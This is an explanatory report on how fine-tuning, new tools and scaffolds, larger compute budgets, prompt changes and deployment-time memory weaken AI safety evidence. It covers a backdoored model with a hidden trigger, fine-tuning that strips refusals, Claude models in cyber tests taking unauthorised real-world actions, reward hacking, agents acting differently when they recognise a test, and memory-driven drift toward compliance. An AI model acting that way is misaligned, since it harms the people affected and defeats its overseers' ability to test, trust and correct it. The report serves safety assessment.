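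OpenAI tests each fine-tuned model in 13 categories, such as harassment, illicit advice and self-harm, and blocks any model that fails too often in one of them. It also tells customers to run their own evaluations. The 13 categories do not include deception or sycophancy, both of which Domingues and colleagues measure. They also omit insecure code, so a model that writes it, as Betley and colleagues deliberately trained GPT-4o to do, could pass in all 13.

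Screening the data has limits. In 2023, OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged only 17% of the harmful instructions that Qi and colleagues used, although GPT-4 flagged all of them when used to grade them. Better screening tools can catch the instructions that the moderation tool missed, but they can do little about Alpaca, because fine-tuning on it weakened refusals even though it contained nothing that such tools are designed to detect.

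Tests of the finished model can catch that kind of damage, but they can miss deliberate sabotage. Qi and colleagues trained one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with a backdoor. Its answers received the worst harmfulness grade for 4.2% of the requests in an ordinary test, and for 63.3% when the requests contained a hidden trigger. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) raises the same concern about current fine-tuning services, because both the training data and the resulting model can look harmless.

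Filters outside the model are the main protection that a service has and downloaded weights lack, since anyone running the weights can leave the filters out. However, a filter designed to detect weapon instructions won't detect a subtly wrong dose.

The checks can change too. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer complained that the same data set and settings that had once produced an acceptable model now produced one that failed. A reply said that OpenAI had released an update to stop this from happening again. A customer who cites a pass as evidence needs to record the date of the test, because "passed OpenAI's safety checks" may mean something different a few months later.

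### Worst-case fine-tuning before release

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot screen the data that others use to fine-tune them. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make it dangerous by fine-tuning it. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) argues that a serious assessment of open weights should include the ways a malicious person could feasibly modify them. If the most dangerous version that experts can make is still acceptable, the developer doesn't have to assess each less dangerous version separately.

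Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical skill and perhaps several million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They applied OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning methods to the larger model, gpt-oss-120b. They first trained it not to refuse requests, then trained one version on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on cybersecurity challenges, with access to a browser and a terminal.

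In biology, testing only the released model would have been misleading. The released model scored zero on one set of questions about biological threats because it refused to answer, but after the extra training it beat the human expert baseline. It still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. Compared with o3, an OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" risk level, it scored one point better on one internal biology test and worse on the rest.

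The cybersecurity training raised scores on professional-level challenges only slightly, within the margin of error, and no version could break into the simulated networks without hints. Other methods, such as imitating a stronger model's successful attempts, added at most four percentage points. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the adversarially trained versions did not reach High capability in either field, and the company published the weights.

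As a safety argument, this has the great merit of not relying on the model's refusals, which anyone can remove. It covers many later versions at once, including most that a less skilled attacker could make with the same methods. But the search for the worst version gives only a lower limit on how dangerous the model can become:

most dangerous version found ≤ most dangerous version possible

The argument therefore works only if the capability the testers measured is far enough below the danger threshold to allow for whatever they missed, which is why some published templates include a safety margin. Wallace and colleagues list several possible gaps in their own tests. Their training data were small and contained no real, previously unknown software flaws. They used simple scaffolds, though other researchers had got better results with more elaborate ones. They also did not try restoring the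 hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the pretraining data.

These gaps grow over time. The published weights will still be available when the same budget buys more computing and attackers can use training methods and data that did not exist in August 2025. A claim based on worst-case fine-tuning therefore needs a date and a list of the methods tried, even though the weights it describes never change.

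It also covers only the harms that the testers studied. Wallace and colleagues looked at biology and cybersecurity. A hospital can't tell from their results whether a fine-tuned gpt-oss will give patients bad advice, or whether training on faulty records will make it behave maliciously.

Part of OpenAI's argument was that other open-weight models were already about as capable in biology. The comparison slightly understated those models' capability, because the team did not give them the same adversarial training. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge the risk that small increases between releases add up. If ten releases in a row each score two points above the last, the tenth is 20 points above the starting level. They expect that even small open models may eventually reach the High level. Worst-case testing would then show that the weights are too dangerous to publish, unless developers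 had found a way to make them resist harmful training.

### Who answers for the modified model

Whether a model is fine-tuned through the developer's service or from open weights, no single party has all the evidence about its safety. The developer knows how it trained the original model, and whoever fine-tunes it knows what the new model is for. A sensible division makes the developer responsible for claims about the original checkpoint and, if it runs a fine-tuning service, about that service's screening and filters. Whoever modifies the model is responsible for showing that it is safe in the setting where it will be used. Some jurisdictions also place legal duties on those who modify a model.

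The clinic first needs to keep some of its 3,000 messages out of the training data for testing. If it trains on 2,000, it can test on the other 1,000, and a test with no failures would support an upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate. If 100 are enough for training, the same result on the remaining 2,900 would lower that limit to about 0.1%. The clinic also needs to test refusals and general conduct, including on subjects unrelated to medicine, because testing on its own messages can't detect the changes that Qi and Betley found in those areas.

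A clinic that fine-tunes a model may get little help from the service's records. Microsoft records only whether a model is deployable, so the clinic can't later use that record to find out whether its model passed easily or only just. OpenAI lets customers view the results of its safety checks, so a customer can copy them into its safety case.

The clinic also depends on OpenAI to keep the model running. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027, and a customer's fine-tuned versions of it will shut down at the same time unless the customer can arrange dedicated capacity. The clinic would then have to adapt a replacement by whatever means are still available, and test it.

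With downloaded weights, the clinic could keep the same model for as long as it liked, without the developer changing it. It could therefore satisfy the frozen-model assumption more easily than most customers. It would also have to supply its own filters and monitoring, and if the developer discovered a dangerous fault in the original weights, the clinic would keep using its copy to sort messages until someone there learned of the fault.

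## New tools and scaffolds around unchanged weights

A clinic that runs its own copy of published weights can keep them fixed for years and still end up with a system it never tested. It might rewrite the system prompt, connect the model to patients' records, or let it work for an hour instead of a few seconds. Each of these changes makes part of the safety case out of date.

A safety case may rely on claims about what a model can do, what it tends to do or what its surroundings allow. The table starts with a model that only sorts patients' messages by urgency and shows which of these claims each change threatens most. It does not cover stored memory.

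| Change | Claim most at risk | What might happen in the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| New system prompt | What the model tends to do | A line asking it to be reassuring makes it underrate chest pain |
| Search and code execution | What it can do, and what it refuses | It finds and passes on advice that it could not have recalled |
| Connected accounts | What its surroundings allow | It cancels an appointment, where before it could only suggest a label |
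| Longer running time | What it can do, and how often it goes wrong | It works through the night with nobody checking |
| More computing per answer | What it can do | It solves problems that were too hard for it in the tests |
| A team of agents | What it tends to do | One agent reads a message, another ranks it, and neither checks the result |

### Better results from the same weights

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) gave an early estimate of how much a model can improve after its first training run, measured as compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with compute *C* reaches a certain score using a technique, and a model without the technique would need compute *C*′ to match that score, the gain is *C*′/*C*.

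Several of the techniques did not change the model's weights. Putting a few solved examples in the prompt improved results on one set of language tasks by as much as increasing training compute more than 26-fold. Asking the model to think step by step matched a more than 9-fold increase on many tests, and an agent program called LATS matched a more than 10-fold increase on a programming test. LATS also used about 80 times as much compute per answer.

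These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and they warn that the inventors of a technique may have picked tests that made it look better. A gain on one kind of task is also narrower than the general improvement from more training. Other techniques in the survey, such as teaching a model to use a web browser, involved fine-tuning, so their results are weaker evidence about a model with fixed weights.

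Later studies kept the model and replaced only the scaffold. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 39 tasks that required reproducing a result from a scientific paper using the paper's code and data. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) used 642 software-repair tasks. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects software-repair results for older models.

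| Model | Lowest score (scaffold) | Highest score (scaffold) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, medium effort | 51.3% (CORE-Agent) | 94.9% (Codex CLI) | Nadgir and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no extended reasoning | 82.1% (OpenCode) | 100% (CORE-Agent) | Nadgir and colleagues |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.6% (SWE-agent) | 53.6% (PatchPilot) | *From Question Answering to Task Completion* |
| Inkling | 84.1% (Pi) | 91.6% (OpenCode) | Dan and colleagues |
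| Kimi K3 | 96.0% (Pi) | 97.7% (OpenCode) | Dan and colleagues |
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% (mini-swe-agent) | 96.6% (Pi) | Dan and colleagues |

Opus 4.6 got a perfect score in CORE-Agent, the scaffold in which GPT-5.4 failed almost half the tasks. GPT-5.4 tried to read the answer off a chart in 56% of its runs there, compared with 1% in Codex CLI. It often did this after failing to run the paper's code, and reading the chart worked only about half the time. An evaluator who had tried only CORE-Agent might have concluded that GPT-5.4 couldn't do the work, which would be a serious mistake if the work were dangerous.

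Dan and colleagues found much smaller effects. In their data the scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in success, while the choice of model explained 2.7% and the choice of task 32%. However, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 solved at least 95% of the tasks in every scaffold, so they had little room to improve. Inkling had more room, and its score changed by 7.5 points.

A scaffold with more tools isn't always more capable. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) lists a set of tasks on which success rose from 80% to 100% when the number of tools fell from 15 to 2. Removing tools therefore needs testing too.

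### More computing and longer runs

The same model in the same scaffold can do more with a larger token budget. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six models at the UK AI Security Institute with far larger budgets than published evaluations normally allow.

| Test | Typical budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain, in points |
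|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The first two gains have a spread almost as large as the gains themselves, and the mathematics test had only 12 problems. The hacking results are more worrying because, on 71 cybersecurity exercises, all ten models for which the institute had data were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. Newer models generally reached higher scores with large budgets. A claim that a model can't carry out some attack therefore needs to state the token budget it applies to.

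Telling the model whether each attempt was right also helped. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. People rarely have the answer to a hard question in advance, but an attacker usually finds out at once whether a break-in has worked.

Time limits can hide abilities too. In one of Nadgir's runs, Opus 4.6 computed the right answer but didn't deliver it within the 45-minute limit, so the run counted as a failure. The same model would succeed for a customer who set a longer limit.

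A longer run also gives a model more chances to do harm. Suppose tests support an upper limit of 0.1% on the chance of a harmful action in an hour of work. If every hour is equally risky, the limit for a 34-hour run is

1 − (1 − 0.001)³⁴ ≈ 3.3%

A model may well be riskier in the later hours of a task than in the first, for example because it has run out of legitimate ways to finish. An hour-long test can't show whether this happens.

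### The Grok incident

The system prompt is probably the easiest part of a system to change, and a mistake in it reaches every user at once. On July 7, 2025, xAI updated software that feeds into Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the update accidentally restored instructions the company had retired. One of them, quoted in Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*, described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The update also made Grok draw on users' posts even when those posts contained extremist views.

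Grok posted antisemitic and extremist content after a faulty update that stayed live for 16 hours. In an apology quoted by Wccftech, xAI described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model". That explanation is only partly convincing, because another model might have resisted the same instructions. But a comparison of Grok's weights before and after the update would have shown no difference.

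xAI had already had trouble with an uncontrolled prompt. In February 2025 Grok briefly blocked results saying that Elon Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. According to Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, the company blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without approval.

After the July incident, xAI published Grok's new system prompt. An operator can guard against this kind of failure by automatically comparing the instructions that reach the model with the approved wording. The comparison has to cover everything the software adds, because in July the retired instructions came in through an update to other code.

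### Refusals when a model can act

Giving a model tools can make it refuse less often, even if nobody intends to change its behaviour. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) reports that five language models refused fewer requests once they could search for and retrieve documents. Adding safety instructions to the prompt restored only some of the refusals. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) describes a similar effect in models that handle images as well as text. With tools, the share of harmful requests they failed to refuse rose by 5.7 percentage points on average, and from 13.6% to 18.1% for Claude Opus 4.6.

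A model may refuse a request in chat but carry it out when it can use tools. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) compares chat answers with tool calls across 2,304 prompts. In the worst cases, models carried out as many as 66% of the requests they had refused in chat. In four of the five models, an internal signal associated with refusing weakened when the model was choosing an action. Restoring the signal reversed only a minority of the unsafe calls in most of the models, so its weakness can't be the whole cause.

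Other experiments found little effect on average. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) graded 60,112 answers from six models on tests of bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and excessive refusal. A scaffold in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting and a scaffold with several agents each lowered the safety score by 0.8 points. A third, which splits a question among several workers and merges their answers, lowered it by 7.3 points. But it often removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions before the workers saw them, so much of the drop may reflect the test rather than the model's behaviour.

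Some models also changed in opposite directions, which is not visible in the averages. On the same sycophancy questions, Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points worse with the third scaffold and Llama 4 scored 18.8 points better, so a customer who had read only the average would have been wrong about both.

*BAITBENCH* (2026) measures reward hacking by programming agents. Switching scaffolds raised GPT-5.4's rate from 50.9% to 58.0% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 71.1% to 67.0%, but neither change was statistically significant. The evidence may be mixed because giving a model its first tool matters more than switching between two scaffolds that both let it act. No experiment here tests this directly, so a customer who adds tools should repeat the refusal tests with the tools connected.

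### A false assumption about the surroundings

Connecting a model to an account can make an existing fault more dangerous without making it more common. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes a model's text output from the actions it attempts and their effects. In its simulated setting, external controls could block the harm while the model kept attempting prohibited actions. If the clinic's booking system rejects every cancellation the model attempts and nobody logs the attempts, the record won't show the fault until an administrator gives the model permission to edit appointments and a cancellation goes through.

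A model's environment can also differ from its documented description from the start. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained access to three organisations' real systems during security tests. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and an assessment of the models' behaviour.

In each test, the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but an outside partner had misconfigured the environment and left the connection open. The models also ran without the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks, which was reasonable only if they could not reach anything outside the exercise. In safety-case terms, the context was false, and checking the weights could not have revealed the mistake. One of the incidents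 happened in January 2026, and Anthropic did not find it until at least August.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September. The models had discounted much evidence that their surroundings were real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. When researchers reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that it was on the real internet, it still went ahead, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name.

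An accurate description alone would therefore not have made the tests safe. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

The operator can check a statement such as "no internet access" before each run, much as the car in the AMLAS guidance measures the light. A small program can try to reach an outside address and cancel the run if it succeeds. The developer can also test how a model behaves when the stated context is wrong. Anthropic's pre-release tests had never included an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. Anthropic has since built one, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models did so about 30%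 of the time. The newer models always said first, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the result may not predict what they would do on the real internet.

### Teams of agents

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single agents with teams running on the same model. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people, which brought the average cost to at least

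(27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) / 100 = $1,445

The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost. In the team version, a project manager divided the work among eight programmers, who couldn't message one another. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's, missing 16 or 17 more of the 28 patients. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but at most about 5 for two weaker models.

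The order reversed on a second task, in which the agents had to build a news recommender that avoided misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models lost between 12 and 17 points. An operator can't predict how a team will behave from a single agent's results, or even from a team's results on another task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Team members kept to their own parts of the program. They ran the finished program on real data less often, so they discovered fewer harmful results, and they were less likely to fix the ones they found. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. The link was weaker for the news recommender. Another Claude model labelled the behaviour and could see how each run had ended, but it had to support every label with a quotation.

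Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most dependable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program and have the manager write a safety specification for everyone. The experiments used only Claude models and tasks designed to make the two goals conflict. Adding agents doesn't always cause problems. Nadgir and colleagues let GPT-5.4 use up to nine helpers at once, and its score stayed between 92.3% and 97.4%.

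### Assessing a model or a configured system

One assessment of the model can serve every customer, but it has to cover configurations that nobody has built yet. To test for dangerous abilities, a developer can try several strong scaffolds with large budgets and report the best result. Like OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss, this gives only a lower limit on what the model can do, so the developer needs a safety margin for later improvements.

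Testing with one scaffold isn't enough for this purpose. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how consistently different scaffolds rank the same models, with higher values meaning closer agreement. The estimates range from 0.15 on a web-browsing test to 0.85 on a version of Nadgir's reproduction tasks, with wide margins of error. Tendencies are even harder to assess this way, because there may be no single worst configuration to test. For example, one scaffold made Opus 4.6 more sycophantic but Llama 4 less so.

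The alternative is to assess the configured system, which means the model together with its prompt, tools, permissions, budget and scaffold. Gringras argues for testing each configuration, and Dan and colleagues report each score for a particular combination of model, effort setting and scaffold. The evidence then describes what people use, but the number of configurations grows very quickly. Ten optional tools give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. With three computing budgets there are 3,072, and running 3,000 tests on each takes about 9.2 million tests for every checkpoint, even with a single system prompt.

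No developer could do this for thousands of customers, so it makes sense to divide the work by type of claim. The developer can assess dangerous abilities once for each checkpoint, using the strongest configurations it can build. The clinic can better test tendencies, since it knows its own configuration and can rerun its 3,000 messages whenever it changes the prompt or adds a tool. The clinic would still know little about rare misconduct outside those messages.

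Limits on the systems around a model can cover many configurations at once. If a clinic's booking system requires a nurse to approve every cancellation, that requirement holds for every prompt, scaffold and checkpoint the clinic might use. However, a nurse has to spend time on each cancellation, and the protection lasts only until somebody gives the model an account with wider permissions.

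## Memory and learning during deployment

A clinic's system can also change through the notes its assistant saves, even if nobody edits the prompt, connects a tool or widens a permission. Suppose a nurse tells the assistant that one patient's chest pain is only a pulled muscle, and the assistant saves a note that chest pain after exercise is usually muscular. A week later, relying on that note, it puts a man who is having a heart attack near the bottom of the list. The clinic is still using the weights it tested, and nobody has released a new version.

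### Where a system keeps what it learns

Pacchiardi and colleagues divide continual learning into three levels, according to what changes and how long the change lasts.

| Level | What changes | When the change ends | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a session | The text in the context window, which is everything the model can read at once | When the session closes | A chatbot follows a correction from ten messages earlier |
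| External store | Notes, documents or saved procedures outside the model | When somebody deletes or replaces them | ChatGPT recalls a preference from last month |
| The system's own parameters | Usually the weights | When later training overwrites it, or an operator restores an old copy | A research model trains on its users' feedback |

One system can learn at several levels at once. New releases and fine-tuning jobs do not count as learning during deployment, because a person decides to start each of them.

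The earlier definition of a frozen system extends to one that learns if the state can change from turn to turn. At turn *t*, the system has state *z*ₜ, receives input *x*ₜ, gives output *y*ₜ and gets feedback *r*ₜ, such as a user's complaint:

*y*ₜ ~ *p*(· | *z*ₜ, *x*ₜ)

*z*ₜ₊₁ = *U*(*z*ₜ, *x*ₜ, *y*ₜ, *r*ₜ)

In a frozen system, the update rule *U* always returns the starting state, *z*₀. Tests before release sample answers from *p*(· | *z*₀, *x*), where *x* is the input. If the state changes during deployment, a user who arrives after 5,000 turns gets answers from *p*(· | *z*₅₀₀₀, *x*), and the test results apply to that user only if the two distributions are close.

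Every copy of a release starts at *z*₀, but different users send different inputs, so the copies' states diverge. Even two users who typed the same words could end up with different systems, because each output is partly random and affects the next state.

The system also affects its own inputs, because people react to its answers and an agent chooses which file to open next. Pacchiardi and colleagues expect this feedback to make behaviour harder to predict than if the inputs came from a fixed source. Pólya's urn, a standard model in probability theory, gives an idea of how much harder. Suppose an assistant has stored two examples of how to handle a doubtful request, one in which it complied and one in which it refused. Whenever such a request arrives, it picks a stored example at random, does the same thing and stores the result as a new example.

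After 98 requests, each copy has 100 examples, and the number in which it complied is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 99. About one copy in ten complies at least 90% of the time, and about one in ten refuses at least that often. If a coin toss had decided each new example instead, nearly every copy would comply between 40% and 60% of the time. The average across copies is 50% either way, so a developer who monitored only the average would not notice that some users now had a very permissive assistant.

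### What products do now

Persistent memory is already common. ChatGPT and Claude can carry information from one session to the next, and Claude Code agents working on the same task can share a file of notes. The paper *DriftGuard* (November 2026) calls persistent memory a standard component of production-grade agents. Some agents also rewrite their own instructions and tools. This is popular with people who build on frontier models, because it doesn't require access to the weights.

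Changing the weights through use is much rarer. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, wrote that no AI lab had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, from early 2026, says that a frontier model's weights are frozen after deployment, and S&P Global (2026) said in February that this was typical of generative AI. Those statements are most of a year old, and an Anthropic researcher had predicted a satisfactory solution to continual learning during 2026. Papers from the autumn still describe agents that learn through notes, instructions and tools, which suggests that practice had not changed much. But this evidence is indirect, because developers don't announce every change to the models they serve.

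Cursor's Composer comes closest among commercial products, since it trains on users' reactions, but each new checkpoint must pass tests before anyone uses it.

Google's Titans design attaches a small memory network to a frozen core, and the small network's weights change in response to surprising input. In Google's Nested Learning, some layers change quickly while others change slowly to protect older knowledge. The model built this way had at most 1.3 billion weights. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that it probably just forgets a little less. *CLaaS* (2026) describes a system that turns feedback from deployment into weight updates.

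### What systems forget, and what they start to do

A network that learns something new can lose what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight learning methods, mostly on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. In one experiment, the model learned to use tools, then to answer financial questions, then biology questions. GEPA, which only rewrites the system prompt, improved the financial results by almost 40%, then lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. SDFT, which changes the weights but trains the model to stay close to its previous version, finished at or above its starting score in all three subjects.

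The methods fared differently when facts changed. The researchers trained the model on differences between monthly copies of Wikipedia, then tested it on both the new facts and facts that had stayed the same. GEPA learned the new facts best. On a scale from 0 to 1, SDFT's score on the unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15, while GEPA's fell from 0.32 to 0.26. A developer therefore can't assume that a system will keep its old knowledge just because it learns through text or because its training discourages large changes. These experiments measured knowledge and skill but did not measure safety.

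Stored memories can make an agent less safe even if they all come from harmless work. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which agents completed ordinary web tasks, saved lessons from them, and were then given harmful tasks in a browser. The agents' weights never changed. As a control, the researchers replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. The table shows the share of harmful tasks each agent carried out.

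| Model | Before storing memories | With memories | With extra instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The control makes it unlikely that longer prompts caused the rise. In a related experiment, where the agents gathered all their memories beforehand, seven models each did worse on three sets of harmful tasks. Zhao and colleagues explain that the memories record how to get things done but not when to stop. Retrieving more memories at once made the agents less safe, and none of the agents recovered as they kept working. The models are older and GPT-4o graded the results, but the effect was consistent.

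Saving examples of refusals reduced the harm, but it also made the agents refuse more ordinary tasks. An operator therefore can't solve the problem simply by adding more refusal examples.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.3, as personal assistants that could rewrite their own instructions, memory procedures or tools. It compared each assistant with a twin that could not rewrite itself. In the final tests, the assistants that had rewritten themselves completed more of the tasks (47.2%, compared with 35.7% for their twins), but they broke a safety rule in 43.9% of the tests and the twins never did. This difference in safety is exaggerated because the researchers had searched for tests that the twin would pass and the changed assistant would fail. Across every test they tried during the search, the changed assistants broke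 a safety rule in 32% and the twins in 24%. One assistant had written itself a tool that hid private details only when asked to, when it should have hidden them by default.

There is less evidence about systems that change their own weights in use, but it points the same way. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, cites work in which agents that trained themselves refused fewer unsafe requests. Another survey, *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), describes experiments in which training a model on a series of new tasks eroded its safety training. Some of the general ability lost in such experiments was recoverable, because the model still had the knowledge but had stopped applying it.

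### Six months with an imaginary coding assistant

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative uses scenarios to describe how this might develop in CodeBot, an imaginary assistant whose weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions.

Before release, evaluators find that CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with exploiting known vulnerabilities, and writes secure code by default. It passes and is deployed. Over the next six months, security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with it for legitimate reasons, and CodeBot becomes better at exploiting software by learning from those conversations. Nobody intended this, and no single conversation would have looked suspicious, but the finding that CodeBot gives only limited help with exploits is now out of date.

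CodeBot's refusals weaken as well. Some users object when it refuses, saying they are security professionals who need the code for a test. Suppose 95 out of 100 of them are telling the truth. If CodeBot learns from users' satisfaction, it learns to give in from all 100 cases, because giving in pleases the five liars too. An evaluator who repeats the original malware request in month six, without arguing, might still get a refusal and conclude that nothing had changed. CodeBot may also have learned to recognise the formal wording of test questions and to be more careful when it sees them.

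If CodeBot then helps with an attack, investigators will struggle to tell whether its original training or its later learning was responsible. They also can't name the version involved, because CodeBot had no separate versions after release.

The story is plausible because Zhao's agents became more willing to act after doing harmless work, and OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. But users' feedback doesn't always make a model more compliant. Composer learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, so CodeBot's developer would have to test which way CodeBot drifts.

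### Testing histories instead of snapshots

Testing a learning system after every update would be ideal, but Pacchiardi and colleagues consider this infeasible when each user's copy keeps changing. They propose evaluating trajectories, the paths a system's behaviour can take as it learns. A developer would run many copies in a sandbox through long simulated histories, switching learning off at regular intervals to measure what each copy can do and tends to do. The inputs can come from scripts (some of which should imitate attackers), simulated users who react to the answers, or the system's own choices.

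For CodeBot, the developer could simulate hundreds of programming teams, including people who argue with refusals, and check the refusal rate every simulated month. This would test the scenario directly, but it would take a lot of computation because each trial is now a whole history. If 300 simulated histories produce no bad outcome, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper limit of 1% on the share that go wrong. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 histories with no bad outcome.

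Even then, the limit applies only if the simulated histories resemble real ones. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay on GreaterWrong, a mirror of the LessWrong forum, casts doubt on whether evaluators can achieve this for long memories. They could generate a memory store of the right size, but months of real work leave chains of cause and effect that are hard to fake.

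A sandbox can also miss a bad outcome. Some learning systems have several attractors, which are patterns of behaviour that reinforce themselves once the system gets close to them. In the urn example, a store full of refusals produces more refusals. Even if every simulated history settles into a good pattern, the developer doesn't know whether a rare series of inputs would lead to a bad one. An attacker could look for such a series.

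Pacchiardi and colleagues would also use the simulated histories to train forecasting monitors. A monitor takes a system's current state and its likely next inputs, and predicts how it will behave later and how uncertain that prediction is. An operator could then stop the learning before any harm occurred. The difficulty is that some systems are chaotic, like the weather, so that tiny differences grow exponentially. Suppose the difference between two nearly identical copies doubles every week. A difference of 0.1% then reaches 10% after *w* weeks, where

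0.1% × 2ʷ = 10%, so *w* = log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6

If the forecast error doubled every week, a rate invented for this example, measuring the starting state ten times more accurately would extend the forecast by only 3.3 weeks. Pacchiardi and colleagues regard how real learning systems behave as an open question for experiments, and warn that finding no chaos in a sandbox does not prove that there will be none in use.

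The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wants evaluators to report validity horizons, meaning how long a result remains good evidence. For a system that learns, the horizon makes more sense as a limit on the amount of learning than as a date. If developers all give feedback at the same rate, a CodeBot shared by 10,000 of them receives more feedback in a day than one shared by ten receives in two years.

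Even a short prediction horizon is useful. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that a system should stop accumulating experience when it reaches the limit of reliable prediction, and that a circuit-breaker should pause or reverse the learning if forecasts start to fail. This seems more practical than trying to predict six months ahead. But if the system has to wait for new tests each time it reaches that limit, it loses some of the benefit of learning during deployment.

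In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a set of slides from February 2026, Chan warns that models may adapt to evaluations that developers run repeatedly. Switching off learning during each test stops a model from learning from the test itself, but the model could still come across the questions later in a user's document.

### Limits, logs and protected parts

A realistic drift bound is too loose to guarantee a low rate of rare failures, but a developer could still use it to decide when a learning model has changed enough to need new tests. The developer has to measure the change from the tested model, because a slow drift will never exceed the bound if each day's model is compared only with the previous day's.

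Logs of what a system has learned would help investigators after an accident. If the system stores notes, reading them may not be enough, since all the memories in Zhao's experiment looked harmless. *DriftGuard* addresses this difficulty by trying to measure how much each retrieved memory contributed to an agent's behaviour while the agent is working. Investigators could also delete one note, run the task again and see whether the fault disappears. Testing notes one by one is slow, though, and harm may come from a combination. Checking every pair in a store of 200 notes would mean testing 19,900 pairs.

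A log is less useful when the weights change, because a list of training examples doesn't show what the model learned from them. A further problem, which Wilf-Townsend points out, is that continuously monitoring individual copies could raise real privacy concerns for users.

Another proposal is to separate the stable parts of a system, which carry its safe behaviour, from the parts that learn. Present models lack this division because the same weights hold safety training and everything else. *Continual Learning in Transition* cites research in which freezing a model's lowest layers largely prevented the recoverable kind of forgetting. *RADE* (2026) recommends keeping fast local changes, such as a new note, apart from slow changes to the shared model, which would stop one user's bad note from reaching everybody. But Zhao's agents became less safe even with completely frozen weights, so protecting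 the model is not enough if the part that learns can still influence its behaviour. Controls outside the model, such as requiring a nurse to approve cancellations, do not have this weakness.

A developer could also repeat some of the safety training. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes a hypothetical daily cycle, similar to Cursor's, in which a model gets a little character training before it goes back to users. Character training teaches a model the values and manner its developer wants. This idea has limited support from Anthropic's experiments, in which the benefits of character training survived further reinforcement learning.

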